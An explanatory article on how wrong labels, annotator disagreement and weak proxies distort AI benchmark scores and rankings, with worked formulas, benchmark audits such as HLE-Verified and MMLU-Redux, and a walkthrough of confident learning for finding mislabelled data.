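# Measurement error, proxy metrics and annotator disagreement in AI training and evaluation

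## What a score is meant to measure and how it can mislead

Developers train AI systems on labeled examples. A label is the answer or judgment attached to an item, and training treats it as true. Testing treats labels in much the same way. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers, and its answer key is the set of labels the rule compares those answers with. Many labels come from annotators, people who classify, answer or rate items, and some now come from other models. Developers usually want a result such as code that works or advice that helps, but they measure it indirectly, by counting passed tests or collecting ratings. Psychologists and economists have long dealt with this kind of gap, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

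### From a patient's question to a percentage

Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers medical questions from the public. The target quantity, meaning what one wants to know or improve, is whether people who follow the advice end up better cared for. Observing that directly would take years, so the company uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in. It writes a set of questions (the task) and pays doctors to write the correct answer to each (the labels). A grader then decides whether each of the assistant's answers counts as correct. The grader could be another doctor, a program that matches answers against the labels, or a model judge, which is a language model that passes or fails each answer. The score is the share of answers that pass.

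A label in the answer key can be wrong because one of the doctors, working quickly, wrote down the wrong dose, or because a guideline changed a month later. The assistant then loses a mark for a correct answer. Researchers call wrong labels in a dataset "label noise", whether they are random or follow a pattern.

Disagreement between annotators is a separate problem. Given the same description of chest pain, one doctor may send the patient to hospital tonight while another would wait until morning, and perhaps neither has made a mistake. But the label then depends on which doctor happened to get the question, and so does the assistant's score.

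The proxy can be poor even if every label is correct and all the doctors agree. Written test questions tend to list the relevant symptoms, whereas a real patient may forget to mention the blood thinner. An assistant that never asks about other medicines could still do very well on the test. If the company trains the assistant on the same doctors' judgments, all three faults affect the product as well as its score.

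### Why a bigger test does not fix a wrong key

A simple equation separates the parts of a score:

observed score = true value + systematic error + random error

Random error averages out over many measurements, but systematic error shifts scores in one direction and does not shrink with more data. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on model judges, makes the same distinction and defines measurement error as the difference between the observed score and the concept that the score should represent.

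*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses height to illustrate the difference between random error and bias. If you measure someone many times with a ruler, each reading will be a little off, but the average will approach their true height as long as the ruler is unbiased. On dating profiles, both men and women overstate their height, and men do it more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would give a very precise estimate of the average height people claim, but that would still be higher than their true average height.

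The medical test can go the same way. Say the assistant truly answers 80% of the questions correctly, and 5% of the labels are wrong. To keep the sums easy, assume that the wrong labels fall evenly across the questions and that a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong label. The assistant then gets credit for 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 of the questions, so the systematic error is minus 4 points. Random error comes from the luck of which questions landed in the test. Its typical size, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n questions, and a 95% confidence interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a test on which the assistant scores exactly 76%, the intervals are these:

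| Questions in the test | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Includes the true 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.1 points | 71.8% to 80.2% | Barely |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 75.2% to 76.8% | No |
| 40,000 | 0.2 points | 75.6% to 76.4% | No |

With 400 questions, the company is rightly unsure of the model's accuracy, but with 40,000 it is nearly certain of a wrong number. The interval is calculated only from the score and the number of questions, so a score of 76% against a flawless answer key would have the same interval. Although the labels were wrong at random, they bias the score downward because, on these assumptions, a wrong label can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong but can never cause an incorrect answer to be marked right.

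Random error is still worth reporting, because it is often larger than a leaderboard suggests. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 39 models whose overall scores ran from 0.43 to 0.70. Only 15.8% of neighbouring pairs in the ranking had non-overlapping confidence intervals, and ten models were statistically tied for first place. Requiring that intervals not overlap is a strict standard, because two models that answer the same questions can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for materials research, reported a more stable result. It resampled its problems 10,000 times, and GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the samples. But every sample used the same answer key, so this stability doesn't rule out errors in the key.

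*L2-Bench* (2026), which covers second-language teaching, checked its rubrics by scoring nine models on 1,000 tasks and then again on only the 504 whose rubrics expert practitioners had reviewed and confirmed. The models' ranking did not depend on the unconfirmed tasks. This is decent evidence that careless rubrics did not distort the order, though the check can't catch a mistake that the reviewing experts shared.

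### A measure can be consistent and wrong

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the target quantity. Jacobs and Wallach liken reliability to precision in statistics and validity to the absence of bias. Their best example of having one without the other comes from medicine.

Some American health systems use models to select patients for programmes that offer extra care. The patients who need care most should benefit most, and many of these models use cost as a proxy for need. Cost is highly repeatable, since adding up the same bills twice gives the same total. But it is a systematically biased measure of need, because it reflects access to care as well as illness. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs. In one model that Ziad Obermeyer and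 colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for the programmes were Black, although known disparities in health might suggest the opposite pattern.

A statistical model of "value added" scored a New York teacher at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Anyone who sees both scores can tell that something is wrong. Repeating the cost measure, however, would not have revealed its fault. Obermeyer's team found it by also looking at how ill the patients actually were.

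### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), a classic psychology paper, addresses that need for other evidence. An employer can validate a test meant to predict sales by giving the test, waiting, and correlating the results with sales. A tester who wants to measure anxiety has nothing so definite to correlate with. Cronbach and Meehl called an unobserved attribute like anxiety a construct. They held that construct validity needs investigating whenever no outside criterion or agreed universe of test content is entirely adequate to define the quality being measured.

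For example, a test's scores might correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The investigator therefore looks for evidence that fits one interpretation but not the other. If the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but negligibly with social class and vocational aim, ambition looks unlikely. No single correlation is conclusive, and the anxiety interpretation holds only as long as the theory of anxiety can account for the whole pattern.

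Cronbach and Meehl also saw that a measure can become more trustworthy than the standard that first justified it. People initially trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot. Later, thermometers proved more consistent than touch, and physics explained why, so people no longer use touch to correct them. Similarly, doctors' ratings are a sensible starting standard for medical answers, but a measure validated against them could eventually replace them as the final authority.

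Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to computational systems, where they thought people too often confused a construct with its measure. They break construct validity into seven aspects. Measurements should look plausible (face validity) and cover every relevant part of the construct (content validity). They should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) without also measuring other constructs (discriminant validity). A score for medical answers that rose with their length, regardless of accuracy, would lack discriminant validity. Measurements should also predict related facts that were not used in the measure, and support hypotheses that people already have good reason to believe. The last aspect is the consequences of using the measurements. Validity is a matter of degree, so there is no threshold at which a benchmark becomes valid.

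They also warn that convergent validity, the agreement between a score and other measures of the same thing, is weak evidence when the measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, counts arrests as though they were crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also count arrests, but the agreement would prove very little. The warning applies strongly to benchmarks, since agreement between two medical benchmarks drawn from the same exam questions would also prove very little.

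For language models, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability such as mathematical reasoning as the construct. If several mathematics benchmarks measure it, their scores across models should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on benchmarks of other abilities. Broader claims are harder to support. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argued that no finite dataset, however well made, could represent something as vague as general "language understanding".

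### What benchmark makers actually do

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark makers attend to any of this. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

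Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only about two benchmarks in five therefore had a widely agreed definition. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence of construct validity was given in 53.4%, but the bar was low, since authors' suggestions that their design better captured users' intentions could count. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

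These percentages are also subject to measurement error. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is moderate agreement, so a few points either way on any one figure shouldn't count for much, and the 16% is so low that an error of that size hardly matters.

The review ends with eight recommendations for benchmark makers. When designing a test, they should define the phenomenon and measure its parts separately, keep out unrelated skills such as producing an awkward output format, choose tasks that represent the whole domain, and be open about the limits of reused data. For example, a competition that bans calculators picks numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark built from its questions is a poor guide to arithmetic on large numbers. Makers should also prepare for contamination,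 where test questions turn up in a model's training data. Once they have results, they should report uncertainty, study the models' errors, and explain why the score supports the claim they draw from it.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because contamination has raised the GSM8K scores. Treating those scores as a measure of "logical reasoning" in general requires further argument.

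The review covers only conference papers, which is a larger gap than it once was. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), the main comparisons between models now appear in press releases and company blog posts, where companies choose which benchmarks to highlight.

### Are rankings sturdier than scores?

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks but still thinks they have worked. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives his view as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), argues that the main scientific product of a benchmark is the ranking of models, and that their individual scores matter less.

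His evidence, presented in an article also called *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, comes mostly from image recognition. Accuracy figures change from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the models' ranking stays largely the same. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to match the standard ImageNet collection in size and differ from it in every other way. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports a similar result for models tested on newly collected images. In one of its comparisons, each of the top thirteen models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points, and none moved by more than one place.

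In the error equation, subtracting one model's score from another's cancels any systematic error they share, leaving the true difference, random error, and any systematic error that affects one model more than the other. This suggests why rankings are reliable as long as a benchmark's faults affect all models about equally.

Rankings of language models are often unstable, as Hardt's article explains. Developers train on huge collections of web text, so one model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. Many benchmarks now combine dozens of tasks into a single ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models. Models used as judges also favour their own answers. The stable rankings of the ImageNet years are therefore weak grounds for trusting a language model leaderboard today.

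One way to correct for unequal preparation is to give every model the same extra training before testing it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) did this with 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks, and the benchmarks' rankings, which had contradicted one another, came into closer agreement. This helps a researcher choose a model to build on, but it is less useful to the company with the medical assistant, whose patients will use the model without that extra training. Even a perfect ranking would not be enough to decide whether to release the assistant, since the best of five assistants may still give dangerous advice. For that decision, the company needs the score itself and some idea of how much the answer key has distorted it.

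## Working out what wrong labels do to a score and a ranking

A model can earn a mark on a benchmark in two ways. It can answer correctly where the answer key is right, or it can give the same wrong answer as a faulty key. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the soundly keyed items, and m the rate at which its answers match the wrong keys. Then:

observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + em

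The medical assistant in the previous section had e = 0.05, a = 0.80 and m = 0, which gives its score of 76%. The distortion is the observed accuracy minus a, which equals e(m − a). Wrong keys therefore lower a score whenever the model matches them less often than it answers the sound questions correctly, as most models do.

Still, m is rarely zero. If the key to a four-choice question is faulty, it is one of the three wrong choices. If the model picks among those three at random when it gets the question wrong, m is about (1 − a)/3, or roughly 0.02 when a = 0.95. Accidental matches are much rarer when the answer is, say, a twelve-digit number.

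### Smaller gaps and reversed rankings

Suppose 10% of the items have wrong labels. A stronger model gets 95% of the correctly labeled items right, and a weaker one gets 90%.

| Model | a | m | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.855 + 0.002 = 85.7% |
| Weaker | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.810 + 0.002 = 81.2% |
| Weaker, matching most wrong keys | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.810 + 0.060 = 87.0% |

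In the first two rows the stronger model stays ahead, but the benchmark understates its lead. Its true error rate is half the weaker model's, 5% against 10%, while its failure rate on the benchmark is only about a quarter lower, 14.3% against 18.8%. A buyer could easily conclude that the better model wasn't worth the extra money.

In the third row the weaker model overtakes the stronger one without answering a single extra question correctly. The difference between two models' scores shows how this happens:

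observed gap = (1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(m₁ − m₂)

If both models match the wrong keys equally often, the second term is zero. The measured gap then shrinks in proportion to the share of wrong keys but, apart from sampling error, the order stays the same. The order reverses only if the weaker model's m exceeds the stronger model's by more than (a₁ − a₂)(1 − e)/e.

Wrong keys can reverse the order of two models five points apart only if the models differ greatly in m. With 10% wrong keys, the weaker model would have to match the wrong keys 45 percentage points more often than the stronger one. With 2% wrong keys, the required difference is 245 points, which is impossible. But if the models are only half a point apart and 5% of the keys are wrong, a difference of 9.5 points in m is enough. So a benchmark with a few percent of wrong keys can separate good models from mediocre ones and still put the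 top two in the wrong order.

A model could get a high m by training on labels from annotators who made the same mistakes as the test's annotators. Exposure to a leaked answer key could also raise m, as could a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) that gives high scores to the key's wrong answers.

### Large image models reproduced annotators' mistakes

The first of these routes seems to have mattered in image recognition. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) studied the test sets of ten common image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and crowd workers checked them. The error rates averaged at least 3.3%. They ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw's sketches, and ImageNet's was 5.8%.

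When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the ImageNet labels, the overall ranking of 34 pre-trained models stayed largely unchanged, but the ranking on the images that had been mislabeled nearly reversed. On these images, NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. Xception fell from 2nd to 24th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first.

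The large models had a high m in the formula. One possible explanation, which Northcutt and colleagues offer, is that label errors follow patterns. A tiger is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player", for example. A model with enough capacity can learn these patterns from the training labels and raise its score by repeating them on the test. Another explanation is that designers had refined the larger models by watching their scores on the faulty test, and the experiments couldn't distinguish between the two.

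To find out how common wrong labels must be to affect the choice of model, they removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of originally mislabelled ones in the test. Each model's accuracy was then a weighted average of its accuracy on the two groups, much like the formula above. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the originally mislabelled images reached about 9% of the test, up from an initial 2.9%. Larger models generally still scored higher on the original labels, so anyone relying on those labels could have chosen the wrong model.

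Some of this reversal comes from the method. No answer can match both the old label and the new one, so a model that matches more of the old labels can match fewer of the new ones. The algorithm also used a ResNet-50 to find suspicious ImageNet labels, and that network's suggested label became the corrected one whenever a majority of the crowd workers accepted it. This probably helped ResNet-50, which came second on the corrected labels, and perhaps the similar ResNet-18. The models' exact ranks are therefore less reliable than the broader finding that large models tended to reproduce the label errors.

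### Corrected benchmarks in 2026

Three corrections of language model benchmarks in 2026 raised scores a good deal but changed rankings very little. One of these benchmarks was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June dealt with errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board and the model rankings stayed similar.

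Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, the hardest group, which Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported as a record at the time. When the corrected version came out, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% and 88%. Because these are different models, the increase reflects both a better model and a more accurate answer key.

The formula gives a rough limit on how much errors in the answer key could have lowered scores. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, or 43%. If no model could have earned a mark on any of those, the highest possible score would have been 57%, and a model that scored 50% would have solved about 87% of the sound problems. The real effect was probably smaller, since models may have earned marks on some of the faulty problems.

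An earlier repair shows how such faults can hide a strong model's lead. In January, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The grader for one had been rejecting correct answers, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 turned out to have solved it. The other had a mistake in the question. Epoch AI corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Each problem was worth about two points on the 48-problem private test, so those two versions could gain about four points while most models gained nothing.

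FrontierMath also illustrates how a difference in m could arise. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 237 of the old version's problems in Tiers 1–3. A company could train a model to reproduce an answer key it holds, including the key's mistakes. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those that Epoch AI held back. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results are not evidence that OpenAI trained the model this way.

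### A corrected key can also narrow gaps

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions across many subjects, allows a more direct comparison because the same models have scores before and after correction. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not determine whether the other 689 were valid. The table gives results for text-only questions. Its last two columns cover only items whose question or answer the team changed.

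| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Revised items, original | Revised items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
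| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points, and the ranking stayed the same. The figures also fit the formula, which says that a model's gain on the whole test should equal its gain on the revised items multiplied by their share of the test. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the revised items and 10 overall, which implies a share of about 26%. Gemini 3 Pro gained 30 and 8, which implies about the same share.

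Correcting the wrong keys cut Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9, but Gemini stayed in first place. If the wrong keys had affected all the models alike, correcting them would have widened the gaps. On the faulty items, Gemini had scored 19.0% and GPT-5.2 14.4%, which added about 1.2 points to Gemini's lead on the whole test. After Zhai and colleagues revised those items, GPT-5.2 did better on them than Gemini, which reduced Gemini's overall lead by about 0.9 points.

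The 19.0% and 14.4% are approximate values of m, because some revisions fixed the wording of a question whose answer was already right. Language models also helped check the items and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. If a mistake common among models got into the new answer key, it would raise the scores of models that make that mistake.

Correcting the items also changed how overconfident the models looked. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from how often it is right. Zhai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the revised items. Faulty items had caused much of its apparent overconfidence.

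### Doubtful keys where the leaders disagree

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, then used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit some of the answer keys. The audit covered the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, the 107 that all twelve models got wrong, and a random sample of 60 that all twelve got right. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every flagged key and upheld 125 of the flags. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the order of only one pair of models.

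DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash both scored 86.83% on the full set, but without the flagged questions Flash scored 89.87% and Pro 89.56%. We can calculate from these percentages that Pro had earned marks on 28 of the flagged questions and Flash on 19. Pro tied with Flash on the full set only because it matched more of the doubtful answer keys. The 0.3-point gap without those questions is far too small to show that Flash is the better model.

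The audit cast doubt on only 4% of the answer keys across the whole set, but its flags were spread very unevenly. They covered 65 of the 107 questions that every model missed (61%), 60 of the 445 that divided the leading models (13%), and none of the 60 that every model got right. A question that every model misses lowers all the scores equally, so it can't affect the ranking. The flags on the 445 questions matter more, because those questions decide which of the leading models comes first.

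The auditor and reviewer judged only 22 of the 125 keys to be plainly wrong. Most of the others were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer, and no clinician had checked the audit. A model may also make the same mistakes as the models it helps assess. If it rejected some correct keys for that reason, part of the two-to-three-point gain would be spurious.

### Why wrong labels matter most near the ceiling

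As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but the number of wrong keys stays the same. Take a test with 5% wrong keys, and let m be zero:

| True accuracy | Observed accuracy | Share of apparent failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 98% |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts the failure rate to a tenth, which could decide whether a pharmacy lets a model check prescriptions unsupervised. But it adds less than one point to the test score. With 300 questions, the standard error at that level is about 1.4 points, so random error would hide the improvement.

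Developers often call a benchmark saturated at about this stage, blame the remaining failures on bad labels, and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether that was justified. They took questions from fifteen older benchmarks and inspected every one that any of several leading models got wrong. They corrected wrong answers, discarded faulty questions, and called the results "platinum benchmarks", meaning tests on which a perfect score should be possible. One faulty item, from a set of elementary word problems called SVAMP, described 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were. The answer was listed as 2.

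The table shows the average number of failures per model in four of the samples:

| Benchmark sample | Failures before cleaning | Failures after cleaning | Share caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

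Faulty labels explained most of the disagreements between the models' answers and the answer key on SVAMP, about half on GSM8K, and almost none on the high-school mathematics questions. The team had to check the questions to find this out. Their counts may miss some faults, because they did not inspect questions where every model's answer matched the key.

A model can still be marked correct on a faulty question. Vendrow and colleagues discarded or relabelled 27 of the 300 GSM8K questions, or 9%, but this cleaning removed only about five failures per model. So on most of the faulty questions, the models had given the answer in the key. They may have read an ambiguous question the way its author did, or remembered the answer from their training data. The share of faulty questions can therefore be much larger than the error they cause in a score.

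So few real failures remained that ordinary label errors could hide them. On the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, OpenAI's o1 at its high setting made two mistakes and the August version of GPT-4o made four. If wrong labels added five false failures to each, the counts would rise to seven and nine. Even with a perfect answer key, the difference between two and four mistakes could easily be luck, so measuring reliability at this level requires both a clean key and a much larger test.

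Those models date from 2024, but the same problem arises with newer models on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in November, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Their failure rates of 2% to 4% are close to the 3.3% average label error rate that Northcutt and colleagues estimated. If the answer key had that error rate and m were zero, about half of the apparent failures of a model that is truly right 97% of the time would come from errors in the key.

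The exam also has a stricter score. Its prompts come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it succeeds consistently on all four across repeated attempts. On this score the top five models averaged 85.8%. A model that answers all four variants correctly still fails the family if one key is wrong. If 3.3% of the keys were wrong and the errors fell independently, about 13% of the families (1 − 0.967⁴) would contain at least one wrong key, nearly as many as the 14% that the top five failed on average.

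The exam's own key is probably much better than that, since its prompts are meant to be easy for people. But Kelly and colleagues built families of prompts only from seed prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. A seed prompt with a wrong key would almost always pass that filter, so catching it depended on human review.

Asking a model the same question more than once can reveal some real mistakes even if the answer key is wrong. If the model passes once and fails once, and the grader applies the key consistently, the two answers must differ. If the question has only one correct answer, at least one of the two must be wrong.

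## Estimating how many labels are wrong and finding them

An auditor can estimate how many labels in an answer key are wrong by checking a random sample. To find the wrong labels efficiently, the auditor needs to rank them by how suspicious they look, so that reviewers, who are usually expensive, start with the most suspicious. In a test of 10,000 questions, a random sample of 200 gives a usable estimate but leaves about 98% of the errors undiscovered. Reviewing a good list of suspects turns up errors much faster, but the share of wrong labels on that list is very weak evidence of the error rate in the rest of the test.

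### Estimating the rate from a random sample

Suppose the company with the medical assistant draws 200 of its test questions at random and pays specialists to answer them afresh. They find 12 wrong keys, so the estimated error rate is 6%. The usual 95% interval would run from 2.7% to 9.3%, but its formula works poorly when errors are rare. If the specialists had found no errors at all, it would run from 0% to 0%, as though 200 clean questions proved the rest of the test clean. The Wilson interval behaves better. For a share p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96, it is:

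(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 errors in 200, this gives an interval of about 3.5% to 10%, and for no errors in 200, it gives 0% to 1.9%. A model that is truly right 95% of the time, and never matches a wrong key, would lose about 3 points of measured accuracy at the low end of the first interval and nearly 10 at the high end. Narrowing that interval to one point on either side would take about 2,200 questions. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled, not for any mistakes by the specialists.

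*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports a large audit of this kind. MMLU is a widely used collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The team drew 100 questions at random from each subject, and 14 experts checked all 5,700, tracing them to their original source where they could. More than 9% of the questions in this checked set, known as MMLU-Redux, were faulty, but the team estimated the error rate for MMLU as a whole at 6.49%.

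The two figures differ because the subjects differ in size. A test might have 900 law questions, 2% of them faulty, and 100 virology questions, 30% of them faulty. If 100 questions were sampled from each subject, 16% of the combined sample would be faulty. Weighting each subject by its size gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, the error rate for the whole test.

An error rate also depends on what the auditor counts as an error. Gema and colleagues counted wrong keys, unclear questions, unclear options, and questions with no correct option or more than one. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions, but only about a third of all the virology questions had a wrong key. The experts did not always agree, and in five of the worst subjects their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.64 to 1.0.

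### Why the rate among suspects is misleading

Auditors often look first at the questions that every model fails, and wrong labels are more common there. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this on VQA v2, a dataset of questions about images, each answered by ten people. If we call a question disputed when at most three of the ten gave the official answer, 13% of all questions are disputed, compared with 53% of those that every model fails. Someone who reviewed only the failures and reported 53% as the rate for the whole dataset would overestimate it by a factor of four.

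The size of the exaggeration is hard to guess in advance. AdVQA, a similar dataset, consists of questions that had fooled models, so the researchers expected more disputed answers there than in VQA v2, but they found fewer.

A flag rate can also be mistaken for an error rate, especially when it comes with a confidence interval. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models' answers with the answer key of MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the usable answers agreed with each other but differed from the key. The Wilson interval for that share is 7.6% to 10.5%. This interval describes how often the models jointly disagree with the key, and nobody had yet checked how often the models were right in those cases.

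Checking a list of suspect labels gives a minimum error rate. If reviewers confirm 50 wrong answer keys in a test of 1,000 questions, the error rate is at least 5%, however they chose which questions to review.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (2019), by Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang, describes an algorithm that lists suspect labels and estimates what share of a dataset's labels are wrong. It suits datasets that sort many items into a few classes. Northcutt and colleagues later used it to pick out suspect labels in their study of ten datasets.

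Suppose the company also has 1,000 patient messages that annotators have labelled as emergency, appointment or self-care. It first trains a classifier to predict these labels. The classifier must never predict the label of a message it was trained on, because it could have memorised that label and would then be too confident in it. The company therefore splits the messages into, say, four parts, trains on three, predicts the labels in the fourth, and repeats this with a different part held out each time until every message has a prediction. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) notes that the original method used four parts.

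Next, the algorithm sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for "emergency" is the average probability of "emergency" that the classifier gives to messages labeled "emergency". The thresholds might be 0.45 for emergency, 0.50 for appointment and 0.80 for self-care. The algorithm then assigns each message to the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If two classes qualify, it picks the one with the higher probability, and if none does, it leaves the message out of the count.

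| Given label | P(emergency) | P(appointment) | P(self-care) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 | Likely emergency, so a suspect |
| Appointment | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.60 | Not counted |
| Emergency | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.02 | Likely appointment, so a suspect |
| Appointment | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Label looks right |

The first two rows show why each class needs its own threshold. This classifier tends to assign low probabilities to emergencies, so 0.48 is high for that class. It tends to assign high probabilities to "self-care", so 0.60 is unremarkable, even though "self-care" is its top choice for that message.

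Counting all the messages this way gives a joint table of given and likely true labels. Here are invented counts, with the number in brackets after rescaling each row to the full number of messages that carry the label:

| Given label (messages) | Likely emergency | Likely appointment | Likely self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (100) | 72 (90) | 8 (10) | 0 (0) |
| Appointment (400) | 9 (12) | 276 (368) | 15 (20) |
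| Self-care (500) | 4 (5) | 36 (45) | 360 (450) |

The 72 messages off the diagonal may be mislabeled, so they go to human reviewers. After rescaling, the off-diagonal cells add up to 92, an estimated error rate of 9.2%. The table also shows the direction of the errors. About 17 messages that are probably emergencies have a less urgent label, and the company would surely want to review those first.

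The method works even if the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as their ranking is sensible. Estimates for small classes are still crude, because with five items in a class, the estimated error rate can only be a multiple of 20%.

A more serious weakness is that the classifier learns from the labels it is checking. If the annotators had marked nearly every message about chest tightness as self-care, the classifier would learn to do the same and would not flag them. Confident learning is good at catching labels that break a pattern but tends to miss errors that annotators make consistently, which is a reason to check its 9.2% estimate against a random sample that specialists judge without seeing the classifier's predictions.

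### When strong models reject the key

Most language model benchmarks are collections of unrelated questions, with no large labelled set to train a classifier on. But many models have already answered these questions, so the easiest way to look for wrong labels is to reread the questions where nearly every model's answer differs from the label.

Used alone, checking the questions that most models get wrong turns up many that are just difficult. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the key for one high-school exam and none in the keys for two other exams. The other rechecked questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see.

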